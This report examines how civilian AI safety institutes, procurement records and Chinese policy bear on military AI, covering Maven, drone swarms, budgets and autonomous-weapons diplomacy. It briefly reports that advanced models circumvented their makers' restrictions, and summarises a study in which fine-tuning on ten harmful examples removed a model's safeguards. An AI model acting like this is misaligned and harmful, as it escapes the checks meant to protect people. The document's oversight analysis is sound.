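France announced its national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, INESIA, in January 2025. It is a network of existing bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE and a government unit of digital experts. The prime minister's general secretariat for defence and national security steers it with the economy ministry's directorate for business.

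INESIA, France's AI safety institute, has less military reach than its link to the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security suggests. The secretariat coordinates security policy across ministries and oversees ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, but it does not command the armed forces or buy their weapons. The armed forces ministry has had its own AI agency since 2024, and INESIA has no published role in checking that agency's work.

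The officials who steer France's INESIA are cleared for defence secrets, and the prime minister could ask it to work on a military question without a new law. LNE also has useful experience, because it helped run a competition, partly funded by the defence procurement agency, on recognising people in television footage. France could therefore easily have its civilian testers evaluate military AI, but whether it does so is not public.

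### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office has legal power, but only over companies. It can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, including through access to its source code, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. If that fails, the Commission can restrict the model's sale or order its withdrawal from the EU market. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine developers.

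The AI Office's powers end where the AI Act's military exemption begins. The office can examine a model that a company sells generally, and so may learn a good deal about the model inside an army's system. It cannot inspect the army's system, prescribe how the army tests it or order the army to switch it off. If the Commission withdrew a model for being dangerously good at cyberattacks, a ministry that already had a copy could go on using it for military purposes, perhaps without further updates.

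Incident reporting is a less obvious link between civilian regulators and military AI. Developers of the largest models must report serious incidents to the AI Office. That duty applies to models, whereas the military exemption covers "systems". If an army's tool misread a map and people died, the developer might therefore have to report the incident. The developer could argue that it arose in an exempt activity or that its contract forbids disclosure. The Act is unclear on this point.

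The table places the four bodies by what they can do about the version the military deploys.

| Body | Be informed | Test | Set the method | Stop use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Contact through TRAINS; no right to information | No known case | Joint task in the Action Plan, no public result | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Research ties with defence laboratory; no right to information | No known case | No | No |
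| INESIA | Possible through the defence secretariat | No known case | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Possibly, through developers' incident reports | No | No | No, only the sale of the base model |

### Does a test of the base model cover the military version?

One could argue, with some merit, that the gap matters little because the military uses the same underlying model as civilians. Training the base model produces most of a system's abilities, and the institutes test versions without safeguards, which resemble what the armed forces ask for. CAISI's partners on TRAINS include the Pentagon, so the findings can reach military buyers. A ministry that knows a model is dangerous in the wrong hands also knows to guard its own copy.

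The case that civilian testing covers military AI is weaker for the models the Pentagon actually runs. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials describe "military-tuned" frontier models, and that suppliers, deployment methods and security levels differ between networks. A model in military use can therefore differ from the one an institute tested in its tuning, supplier, deployment method and security level.

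CAISI's tests anticipate the removal of refusals better than other changes to a model, since its evaluators often test models without refusals. But these tests measure the most harmful output a malicious user could get from a model. They do not test whether a model that refuses less also becomes less careful, for instance by ranking targets on evidence it would previously have called too weak.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the customer's work, can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards from a version of GPT-3.5 with only ten harmful examples, at a cost of under 20 cents. Harmless training data also weakened the safeguards, though less. An institute's report on the base model therefore no longer fully applies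 once the customer fine-tunes it.

A model trained further on secret reports about air defences could be more useful to a thief than anything CAISI examined, so a test of the base model shows only the minimum danger. Classified data also makes performance harder to test, because accuracy on public photographs is a poor guide to accuracy on radar images or intercepted calls, and a civilian evaluator without the right clearance cannot compare the two.

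The effects of a model's mistakes depend on the tools connected to it. The same model might draft a memo in an office or, inside the Maven targeting system, search intelligence databases and rank targets. Errors also accumulate across the system's components. In a hypothetical system, the model reads a report correctly 98 times in 100, the search tool finds the right report 95 times in 100, and the mapping tool places it correctly 97 times in 100. If the errors are independent, the whole system is right in 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97, or about 90 per cent, of cases, but a tester who examined only the model would report 98 per cent.

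The tools available with a model can make the military version less capable as well as more capable. One official told Vincent that GenAI.mil users could not build agents there, and that work that took 20 minutes with Claude at home took four hours on government systems. An institute studying the risks of agents would be examining a feature this portal did not have.

The base model changes too. In September Emil Michael told reporters that the department had moved all of its Maven work from Claude to other vendors months earlier. He said users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok much faster, but he cited no error rates. A civilian institute unaware of the switch might have kept studying a model that Maven no longer used.

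A civilian institute's test of a base model gives a good first estimate of the harm if the military version leaks or an insider uses it to plan an attack. The test is little help with mistakes in the model's own work, such as misidentifying a building, so military testers have to run their own. It is of some use for behaviour such as deceiving operators, because a tendency in the base model may survive fine-tuning, but testers can't assume that it will.

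As a modest remedy, the department could give CAISI the altered model on a classified network and have it repeat the tests it ran on the base version. Differences in the results would show what the alterations had done. The May agreements already support classified testing, but the Pentagon, as the customer, would have to consent, and the vendor might have to as well. Testers would still need military specialists to judge the targeting work.

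### Reach in the other direction

Defence and intelligence bodies have been gaining influence over civilian models, while civilian institutes have gained almost none over military ones. The main American instrument is the White House order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up the voluntary tests. The NSA's director uses a classified benchmark of cyber abilities to decide which models are "covered frontier models". He consults the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, and may bring in others from the Department of Defense. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence, so the NSA's designation does not itself delay a release.

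Budd read the order as also letting the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The wording is ambiguous, since "such a determination" could refer only to the threshold. If he is right, a defence agency would control what civilian scientists learn about civilian products.

One argument for the arrangement is that few civilian bodies know as much as the NSA about breaking into computers. Budd, who wanted CAISI to keep publishing, also wanted it to work with the NSA. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the June directives as a more cautious approach after evidence that advanced models had circumvented their makers' restrictions. Axios was less favourable, reporting that the policy focused on cyber and national security rather than on AI safety more broadly. The NSA also has an interest as a customer, since it reportedly uses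 Anthropic's Mythos model and may want the same ability it is supposed to assess as a danger.

Secrecy makes it hard to judge how the system works. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Reuters reported in October that CAISI plays a part in the framework, although the order does not mention it.

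The chain of command is also changing. Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, at the time Sean Cairncross. That month Trump also made the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, his AI czar, a role in which he leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). In November Clayton was due to take over the cyber director's office while its nominee awaits Senate confirmation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). If both plans go ahead, some of the government's civilian model testers will report in part to the head of the intelligence agencies.

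Critics told the Associated Press that closer White House control could lead officials to alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others expected it to give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but even with more money the centre would be of little use outside government if it published nothing.

The NSA also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies' models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had told the government first, had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, but they announced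 no pause.

The reported request appears to have had no legal force. The NSA had an obvious protective reason to make it, since attackers could exploit a published method before anyone replaced the weak codes. But the NSA also breaks foreign codes, and outsiders cannot tell whether it wanted time to repair the weaknesses, time to use them, or both.

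## What procurement records show in the United States, United Kingdom and Europe

Safety institutes have no right to know which AI models the armed forces use, but purchasing records give the public part of the answer, because defence ministries have to account for public money. These records are also the best public evidence of whether a ministry buys what its principles describe, though each type of record settles a fairly narrow question.

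| Record | What it can prove | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Budget request | What the ministry wants to buy, and roughly for how much | Whether legislators will agree; classified details |
| Solicitation (a public call for proposals) | What the ministry asked companies to offer | What it bought, and on what terms |
| Award notice | Supplier, purpose, and a value or ceiling | Money actually spent; limits on use |
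| "Other transaction" agreement | That a deal exists, often with its ceiling | Most of the negotiated terms |
| Audit report | Whether officials followed their own rules | Classified programmes; anything after the audit |

A contract's ceiling is the most a ministry may spend under it, and actual spending may be far lower, though press reports often treat ceilings as sales.

Many American AI deals are other transaction agreements, which Congress created to attract companies that avoid ordinary government paperwork. These agreements fall outside most federal purchasing regulations, so officials and the company negotiate matters such as data rights and testing case by case. Burkhart, McAdams and Beard (2026), in *An Offeror's Legal Guide to Commercial Solutions Openings*, explain that the department can now go straight from a simplified call for commercial products to a production agreement.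 That can remove the separate prototype stage, one of the few points when outsiders might learn whether a product passed its trials.

### A drone swarm notice, line by line

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) published a call for drone swarms, *Swarm Forge Prototype Project* (2026), on 16 March. Swarm Forge is one of the seven leading AI projects in Hegseth's January memorandum. The notice concerns weapons, so Directive 3000.09, the department's strictest AI rule, applies to much of what it describes.

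| Wording in the notice | Plain meaning | The department's own policy |
|---|---|---|
| "5-page whitepaper" | Companies apply with a short paper and a one-page chart | No rule on length; test evidence would come later |
| "meaningful human command" | Undefined | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
| "in 90 days or less" | Time for a tested swarm package to be ready for operational units | Developmental and operational tests; senior review before fielding, with no fixed length |
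| Lacks "the inventory and the doctrine" | The forces have no settled way of fighting with swarms | Officials must see adequate training and tactics before fielding |
| "non-deterministic manner" | The same situation may produce different behaviour | Tests must look for unanticipated behaviour |
| "end-to-end autonomous completion" of "Find, Fix, Finish" | The swarm locates, tracks and attacks | Senior review if the weapon selects its own targets |
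| Communications "Denied, Degraded, Intermittent or Limited" | The operator may lose contact | Must break off or ask for input if it cannot stay within its limits |

The oddest part is the phrase "meaningful human command", which is not the directive's standard and sounds close to "meaningful human control", the wording that American diplomats reject at the United Nations. The office may have meant nothing by it. But a company designing a swarm can't tell from the phrase whether an operator must pick each target, pick a group of targets or only launch the drones.

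DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026) quotes further terms of the call. The office wanted the swarm to need "minimal operator intervention", and it wanted users to be able to adjust "confidence thresholds and classification types" during a mission. A confidence threshold is the score above which the software treats an object as a target. Lowering it from 90 to 60 per cent would find more hidden vehicles but also produce more false matches. Tests at 90 per cent would reveal little about the error rate at 60, so a unit in the field could use the weapon at a setting that nobody had tested. The directive requires a new review for a substantial change to algorithms or targets, but it is unclear whether a changed setting counts.

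The office also allowed officials to use AI to assess the proposals, provided that people made the final decision on awards. It was less specific about human control over the attacks.

The published overview mentions neither safety nor Directive 3000.09. The omission isn't a breach, because the directive binds the department whether or not a notice repeats it, a demonstration against dummy targets is not fielding, and the reviews may have been under way in private. Still, the department could easily have added a line naming the directive. A company that read only the notice would learn that its product had to be fast and autonomous, but not that three senior officials might have to approve it.

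Other notices from the same months described the human role differently. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, offered $100 million in prizes for software that turns a commander's spoken or written orders into instructions for drones. In the announcement, the general in charge called the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always understand what the system is doing and why (DIU 2026). That is close to the EU's civilian standard of human oversight, but it appears in a quotation and not among the requirements. When DIU launched a $30 million contest in May for driverless vehicles to move people and goods for the Army, it did cite improved safety as one of the benefits of civilian robotaxis (DIU 2026).

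### American contracts for frontier models

In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google and xAI, a month after a similar one with OpenAI. Each was worth up to $200 million, though Breaking Defense (2025) noted that the companies would receive the full amount only if the office exercised all its options. Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype other transaction agreement. According to MeriTalk, the office said the four companies would develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas". Fortune (2025) noted that it gave few other details.

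That announcement did not disclose the two uses that Anthropic's terms prohibited. Outsiders learned of them only from the later dispute and its court filings. They know some of OpenAI's limits because the company published them.

The May 2026 agreements are even less informative. In its release, the War Department named eight companies that will put AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. They include chip and cloud suppliers as well as model developers. The stated purpose is "lawful operational use", which is similar to Hegseth's contract term. The department gave no prices and did not mention tests, limits on use or human control, but it promised to avoid dependence on any one vendor.

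CDAO (2026) counted over 1.6 million GenAI.mil users by June, up from 1.3 million in May, and "tens of millions of prompts". Even 99 million prompts would be only about 60 per user in six months, so many users probably tried the portal just a few times. ChatGPT and Grok had not yet joined it, so the count mostly covers people who used Google's Gemini for unclassified work. The office also reported hundreds of thousands of AI agents. That is hard to reconcile with an official's complaint to DefenseScoop that users could not build agents there, unless the two meant different things by "agent".

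### Maven's budget

The targeting and command system Maven has the longest procurement record. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017, and Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* recounts that Palantir then took over. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) reports that the contract's ceiling started at $480 million in May 2024. A year later officials raised it by $795 million, to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, because they expected a surge in demand (DefenseScoop (2025)). The accounts differ on dates, since CSIS says the Maven Smart System was added to that contract in autumn 2025.

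Feinberg's March 2026 memo made Maven a permanent programme, or "program of record". He set a deadline of the end of the fiscal year in September, which DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* called ambitious. The budget line that includes Maven was about $103 million in 2025 and $240 million in 2026. The department asked for more than $2 billion for 2027 and plans to request over $1.9 billion in each of the following four years.

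More than $1.5 billion of the 2027 request would widen access to Maven. Palantir's contract allows less than that in total through 2029, so the department would need to raise the contract's ceiling or award another contract.

Formal status should make Maven easier to oversee, because Congress can follow a named programme from year to year. Officials also wrote that the new money would "establish rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear accountability, which is the most explicit promise on testing in any of these spending records. The department published it after American forces had used Maven to help strike thousands of targets in Iran. Earlier tests probably existed, but the word "establish" suggests that the department had no common standard for them.

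The record of another purchase from Palantir contains little detail. *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo, entitled "Funding Palantir", that Feinberg signed on 4 August 2026. He ordered officials to find up to $243.9 million by the end of March 2027 for services that help the department understand delays in producing munitions. He named no product or source of funds. An official called such memos standard practice for many companies but declined to name another example. Feinberg also did not address the justification that federal buyers must normally give for a purchase without competition (Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*).

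### Two budget requests

The 2026 budget request was the first with a dedicated line for autonomy and AI, at $13.4 billion. Most of it was for drones, uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and their supporting software. MeriTalk reported that only $200 million, or about 1.5 per cent, was specifically for AI and automation, and another $150 million was for modernising old business systems. The $13.4 billion figure therefore greatly overstates spending on AI models.

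The 2027 request has no directly comparable line. The Department of War's slides, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), list $53.6 billion for "drone dominance" and $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems. The larger sum covers several years and includes $14.4 billion for defence against enemy drones. The law firm Greenberg Traurig counts another $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems, including $46 billion for computing infrastructure.

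The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which would receive the drone money, had $225.9 million in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) puts the group's 2027 request at $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. The detailed tables in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) put $53.6 billion of this in a single research line, with no number of drones. The same document lists five fireboats separately, at $273 million. An official told Task & Purpose that the request brings all unmanned work under coordinated oversight for the first time. Officials also argued that drones change within weeks, so buying one fixed model for years makes no sense (DefenseScoop (2026)). Both arguments are reasonable, but neither explains why so large a request has so few lines. A further $2.4 billion is for "AI-Enabled Deterrence",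 whose details are classified.

None of this money was certain when the department requested it. Most of the drone funding depended on a reconciliation bill, a separate budget law outside the annual defence appropriation (Breaking Defense, 2026). In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee objected to paying for core defence needs with one-time money. It noted that the department had committed only half of its previous reconciliation funds almost a year after Congress approved them.

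### Spending on tests

The Pentagon publishes no total for AI testing because most test costs fall within individual programme budgets. For example, the $4.5 billion request for software that lets drones work together includes testing but does not list its cost separately. The table therefore compares purchases with figures for the two testing bodies where these are known, CAISI and the Pentagon's operational test office.

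| Item | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, the civilian testing centre | $10 million a year | Budget |
| Operational test office | Over $300 million a year | Saving Hegseth expected from the 2025 cut |
| Four frontier-model contracts | Up to $400 million a year | Ceilings, spread over two years |
| Budget line that includes Maven, 2026 | $240 million | Planned spending |
| The same line, 2027 | Over $2 billion | Request |

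The department could spend 40 times CAISI's budget on four contracts for models of the kind CAISI evaluates. This ratio does not measure safety, because testing a model costs much less than running it for a million people, and the military services pay for their own trials. It is more worrying that the department planned to multiply Maven's budget line by about 20 in two years, while it halved the staff of the office that checks whether military tests are realistic.

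### Britain, France and Germany

European governments publish less about each purchase than the United States does. Under Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a member state may withhold information if disclosure would harm its essential security interests. British buyers can withhold details on similar grounds.

The British Ministry of Defence gave Palantir a contract worth about £240 million without competition in December 2025. Their previous agreement, from 2022, was worth £75 million. The public notice for the new contract described software for analysing data to support decisions up to and including live operations. In September 2025 the government had announced a wider partnership with Palantir that could lead to £750 million of work over five years. It also announced a £400 million cloud contract with Google that month. Britain also plans to spend £1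 billion on a "digital targeting web" that would link sensors to weapons.

The British announcements focused on investment, jobs and control of data. They included no test results and set no minimum standard for human review of the software's output. Joint Service Publication 936 requires the ministry's teams to produce that evidence but does not require them to publish it, so a reader cannot tell how well a system was tested. The Palantir contract is worth roughly four times the British AI Security Institute's annual budget.

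France's armed forces ministry announced its framework agreement with Mistral in January 2026 but did not give a price. The agreement covers the forces and some public research bodies, and the ministry's AI agency manages it. The ministry emphasised that the models would run on infrastructure under French control. This addresses the same risk as NSPM-11, that a vendor could switch off or alter a system the forces depend on, but it does not ensure that the models are accurate. The price and purpose of the €50 million Airbus contract are public, but its testing terms are not.

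Germany gives its parliament the most say over defence purchases. The defence ministry must submit every purchase above €25 million to the budget committee of the Bundestag, the lower house. In February 2026 the committee approved first orders of attack drones from two German companies, Helsing and Stark, for roughly €270 million each, and limited how far the ministry could expand the orders. Committee members see the contract papers, which are not public, though details often reach the press. Helsing has said that a person stays "in or on the loop" for its drone's critical decisions, which could mean that the person approves each attack or can only stop one.

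The EU's European Defence Fund, which pays for joint research and development of military equipment, has the clearest term on human control in European military spending. Under the 2021 regulation that created it, the fund may not support lethal autonomous weapons without the possibility of meaningful human control over decisions to select and attack human targets. This is binding law, and the nearest the EU has come to legislating on military AI. But it requires only the "possibility" of control and does not cover strikes on objects. It also restricts only EU funding, so any member state can develop an excluded weapon with its own money.

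### What the records cannot show

A public notice without a safety clause is weak evidence that the contract lacks one, because the clause may be in an annex. Procurement records also rarely show how soldiers use a product. A headquarters can buy a model to summarise reports and later use it to rank targets without any new purchase. A supplier can also add AI, unannounced, to software that a ministry already rents. Classified programmes may appear only as a spending total, or not at all.

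Auditors can find what procurement records don't show because they read internal files and interview staff. The GAO's finding that Pentagon projects did not always follow the department's responsible AI guidelines is better evidence of a gap between policy and practice than any procurement notice or budget line. But audits take a year or more, and Hegseth wants the latest models deployed within 30 days of their public release.

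### The Super Intelligence Office

The Pentagon office behind many of these records has moved repeatedly within the department. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) traces it to a joint AI centre set up in 2018 under the department's chief information officer. The CDAO replaced the centre after a December 2021 memo and reported directly to the deputy secretary. In August 2025 Deputy Secretary Feinberg put it under the under secretary for research and engineering, which the research service called "an effective demotion". The centre's first director, the retired general Jack Shanahan, thought the move signalled to the forces that AI was not a priority.

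Andrew Mapes, the office's acting deputy head at the time, disagreed. He told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change had made AI more prominent and that his staff no longer had to run their own business office. Events have supported Mapes on speed and money. The change also has a drawback for oversight, because the office that deploys AI and drafts the responsible AI guidance now reports to the same under secretary who runs the Barrier Removal Board and oversees test standards.

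In November 2026 the department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office, following Trump's September order on terminology. Its head, Cameron Stanley, said existing programmes, solicitations and partnerships would continue. The office's redesigned website names only Stanley and Mapes, where earlier versions listed other officials and their posts. Vincent also reported that Pentagon spokespersons would not say who directs the Maven programme. A person familiar with the office said that Colonel Molly Solsbury, whose appointment DefenseScoop had reported in August, no longer held the post and that several other senior jobs were empty.

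The department had months to prepare, and it did not answer a direct question about a programme for which it wants more than $1.5 billion next year. The names may still return, since reorganisations often leave websites out of date. A member of Congress can still demand the name, but a company, journalist or officer who finds a fault in Maven no longer has a public list showing whom to call.

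## China

China's leaders say that the civilian and defence sides of the economy should form one system, but the country has no single set of AI rules for both. The government joins up research, companies and purchasing across the two sides, but its civilian AI rules do not cover the armed forces, much as in Europe and the United States. Western governments buy much of their military AI from civilian companies but keep separate rules for civilian and military use.

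### Military-civil fusion and the 2017 plan

Military-civil fusion is the policy of linking civilian companies and universities to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), so that technology moves in both directions. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces its roots to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged military factories to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the current term in 2007, and Xi Jinping made the policy central to defence planning. Xi wants the PLA to draw on the whole economy and civilian firms to compete for contracts that state arms makers used to dominate. Officials now use the phrase less often in public, for unclear reasons, but the goals have not changed.

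The Chinese state has unusual power over companies. The Belfer Center notes that Chinese laws compel them to cooperate with state security bodies on request. But the PLA still advertises for suppliers and pays them, which it would have little reason to do if it could simply take what it wanted. Military-civil fusion does not seem to deliver every Chinese invention to the army automatically, although foreign politicians sometimes talk as if it did.

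The State Council, China's cabinet, made military-civil fusion one of six main tasks in its New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017. It told universities, companies and military industry to set up regular channels for exchanging AI technology, and it wanted AI to give "strong support to command and decision-making", war-gaming and defence equipment. The plan also called for AI laws, ethical norms and safety assessment by 2025, but did not connect them to the military task.

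### What the civilian papers cover

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese paper on AI *anquan* may deal with accidents, cyberattacks and political stability together. The table shows how the main civilian papers since 2017 treat *anquan* and defence.

| Paper | Force | Safety and security | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI services (Cyberspace Administration and six other bodies, in force August 2023) | Binding | Lawful content and training data; security assessment for services that could sway public opinion | Cover only services offered to the public |
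| Global AI Governance Initiative (Xi, October 2023) | Diplomatic statement | AI should stay under human control | States, above all major powers, should be prudent and responsible with military AI |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (national cybersecurity standards committee, September 2024; version 2.0, September 2025) | Voluntary | Flaws in models, misuse, loss of control | Misuse of AI to make nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons, not the army's own systems |
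| "AI Plus" opinions (State Council, August 2025) | Instruction to state bodies | Errors, opacity and discrimination in models | None of the six priority fields is defence |

The generative AI measures exclude any organisation that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. This exempts a PLA headquarters that runs a chatbot only for its officers, just as it exempts a bank that runs one only for its clerks. The measures have no clause like the EU's that specifically excludes military purposes.

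China's older and stronger statutes do single out the armed forces. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 and the Data Security Law of 2021 leave the protection of military networks and data to the Central Military Commission, the body under Xi that commands the forces. These are exemption gaps, but China's lawmakers, unlike the EU's, named the body that must fill them. The commission can issue regulations for the forces without publishing them, so outsiders cannot tell how well it has filled the gaps.

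A civilian check may still give the PLA some information about a model it adopts. Companies that offer chatbots to the public normally assess them first, following a technical document of February 2024. Testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The risks they look for begin with content that threatens the state or contradicts official values, followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights. The results are useful for judging whether a model will embarrass the government, but almost useless for judging its ability at military tasks such as distinguishing a fishing boat from a landing craft.

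### Intelligentized warfare

PLA writers divide military modernisation into mechanization, which added machinery; informatization, which added networks and data; and intelligentization, which adds AI. In "intelligentized warfare", AI helps to find targets, plan operations and direct unmanned weapons. According to the Belfer Center, China officially confirmed intelligentization as a modernisation goal in 2020.

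Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul explain in *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) how the idea fits the PLA's theory of how to win. PLA doctrine calls for paralysing an enemy by striking the points on which everything else depends, such as sensors, communications and command posts. Under a related concept, "multi-domain precision warfare", AI helps identify those points by combining data from satellites, ships, aircraft and the internet.

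The PLA also hopes that decision-support software will make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. If commanders buy a tool because they doubt their officers' judgement, those officers will find it hard to overrule the tool, which weakens human control.

Little is public about how the PLA tests AI. The Central Military Commission's regulations on testing equipment took effect in February 2022, and state media described a sequence of performance trials, operational trials and in-service checks. The sequence resembles Western practice, but the description covers equipment in general and doesn't make clear whether the PLA has separate procedures for models that change after delivery.

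Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found that Chinese military researchers expressed both enthusiasm and doubt about DeepSeek's models in journal articles. Researchers at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy judged the R1 model too big for small autonomous platforms. Researchers also reported that V3, the base model for R1, sometimes gave unstable or high-risk advice, such as overly aggressive target assignments. Other analysts criticised tests for their small samples or worried that opaque reasoning would erode human oversight.

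Researchers who support DeepSeek have proposed remedies that include watermarks and stricter log-ins, but these proposals are not orders. The measures would help to show who had used or altered a model, but not whether its target list was right. In November 2025 the Belfer Center wrote that China, unlike the United States, Britain and India, had not yet formalised principles for military AI, though the PLA may have unpublished ones.

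Beijing has made Washington some promises on human control. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, reports the US treasury secretary's account of a broader understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes it as covering major strikes and notes that neither side has explained how it would work. "Involved" is also a weak word, since it would cover an officer who launches a weapon that then picks its own targets.

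### Five features of an unacceptable weapon

China's diplomats have been more specific than its generals about military AI. At the UN talks on conventional weapons in December 2021, they presented the foreign ministry's *Position Paper* (2021) on how states should regulate military AI. CNA, an American research organisation, quotes its central demand that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control". The ministry added that people should be able to suspend such weapons at any time. It also opposed using an advantage in AI to undermine other countries' sovereignty, a complaint about American power as much as about AI.

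In a working paper for the same talks, China (2022) called for a balance between "legitimate defense development and humanitarian concerns" and divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which have five features, and acceptable ones.

Suppose an army launches twenty small armed drones along a coast to look for mobile air-defence radars. Each drone compares what it detects with a stored list and attacks the first match without human approval. An operator can recall the drones by radio, although jamming may block the signal. Engineers froze the software before delivery.

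| Feature | China's meaning | The drones |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough explosive, and the means, to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the whole task | Doubtful: an officer chose the coast and can send a recall |
| Impossible to terminate | Nobody can stop the weapon once it starts | No: a recall signal exists |
| Indiscriminate killing | Kills and maims whatever the conditions, situation or target | No: it attacks only listed radars |
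| Evolution | Learns from its surroundings and exceeds human expectations | No: the software is frozen |

The drones clearly have one of the five features and at most two, so they do not count as unacceptable. They still would not count without the recall signal, because they would attack only radars and would not learn. The natural reading is that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five features, so a developer can keep a weapon out of the category by adding an off switch. China described the list as "not limited to" these features, which could mean a weapon needs still more.

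Few commanders would want a weapon with all five features. The law of armed conflict already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and China has been a party to the relevant protocol to the Geneva Conventions since 1983. A ban based on the list would therefore prohibit very little that is both lawful and useful.

China's definition of an acceptable weapon is stricter than its list of unacceptable features suggests. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must comply with the law and always remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend it at any time. If jamming blocks the recall signal, the drones also fail this test. They would then be neither acceptable nor unacceptable, and China has not said what should happen to such weapons. The American directive would at least require senior review.

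There is a case for the narrow list as a first step, since states have argued over definitions for more than a decade and a ban on the most extreme weapons might be the only one every major power would sign. But such a ban would also let China support a treaty that put almost no limits on its own forces. In 2018 its delegation backed a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them.

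That helps to explain China's stance at the November 2026 review conference in Geneva. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), summarising a Guardian report, lists China among the states that expressed support for, or openness to, a new protocol. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that delegates replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped "prohibitions and restrictions" to satisfy Russia. Delegates must now produce an instrument by consensus, so China can veto any definition wider than its own.

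### What the PLA asks for

China's public procurement notices are the best evidence of what its military wants from AI. Most of the systematic research on these notices comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where McFaul, Probasco and their co-authors work.

Probasco and colleagues used keyword searches and a language model to collect more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They translated the requests with a model, then read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese originals. Their report covers command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting.

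Most of the targeting requests were for systems to find, identify and track targets, and a few were for systems to assess damage afterwards. Many involved detecting submarines, where the United States has an advantage. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. Others asked for systems to generate deepfakes, including portable ones for use in Tibet. Budgets were mostly small and deadlines were often three to six months, which suggests the projects were experiments. The researchers found no requests for major weapons.

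Some buyers set numerical standards. For facial recognition cameras, they demanded an error rate below one in ten million, and up to 97 per cent accuracy on a face turned 60 degrees to the side. Testers can check figures like these, but a wrong match at the gate of a base does much less harm than one in a targeting system.

McFaul and colleagues studied 2,857 award notices from the same two years to find out who wins the contracts. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. This total is less than half the ceiling of Palantir's Maven contract alone, so the public notices must cover only part of Chinese spending. The study covers 1,560 winners and examines in detail the 338 that won at least two contracts.

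Among the 338 contractors, state-owned companies still received $242.9 million, or 63 per cent of the disclosed value, in contracts averaging about $747,000. China Electronics Technology Group, a state maker of military electronics, won 90 contracts, more than any other state company. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 were "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not report state ownership. They won 764 contracts, the most of any group, averaging about $170,000.

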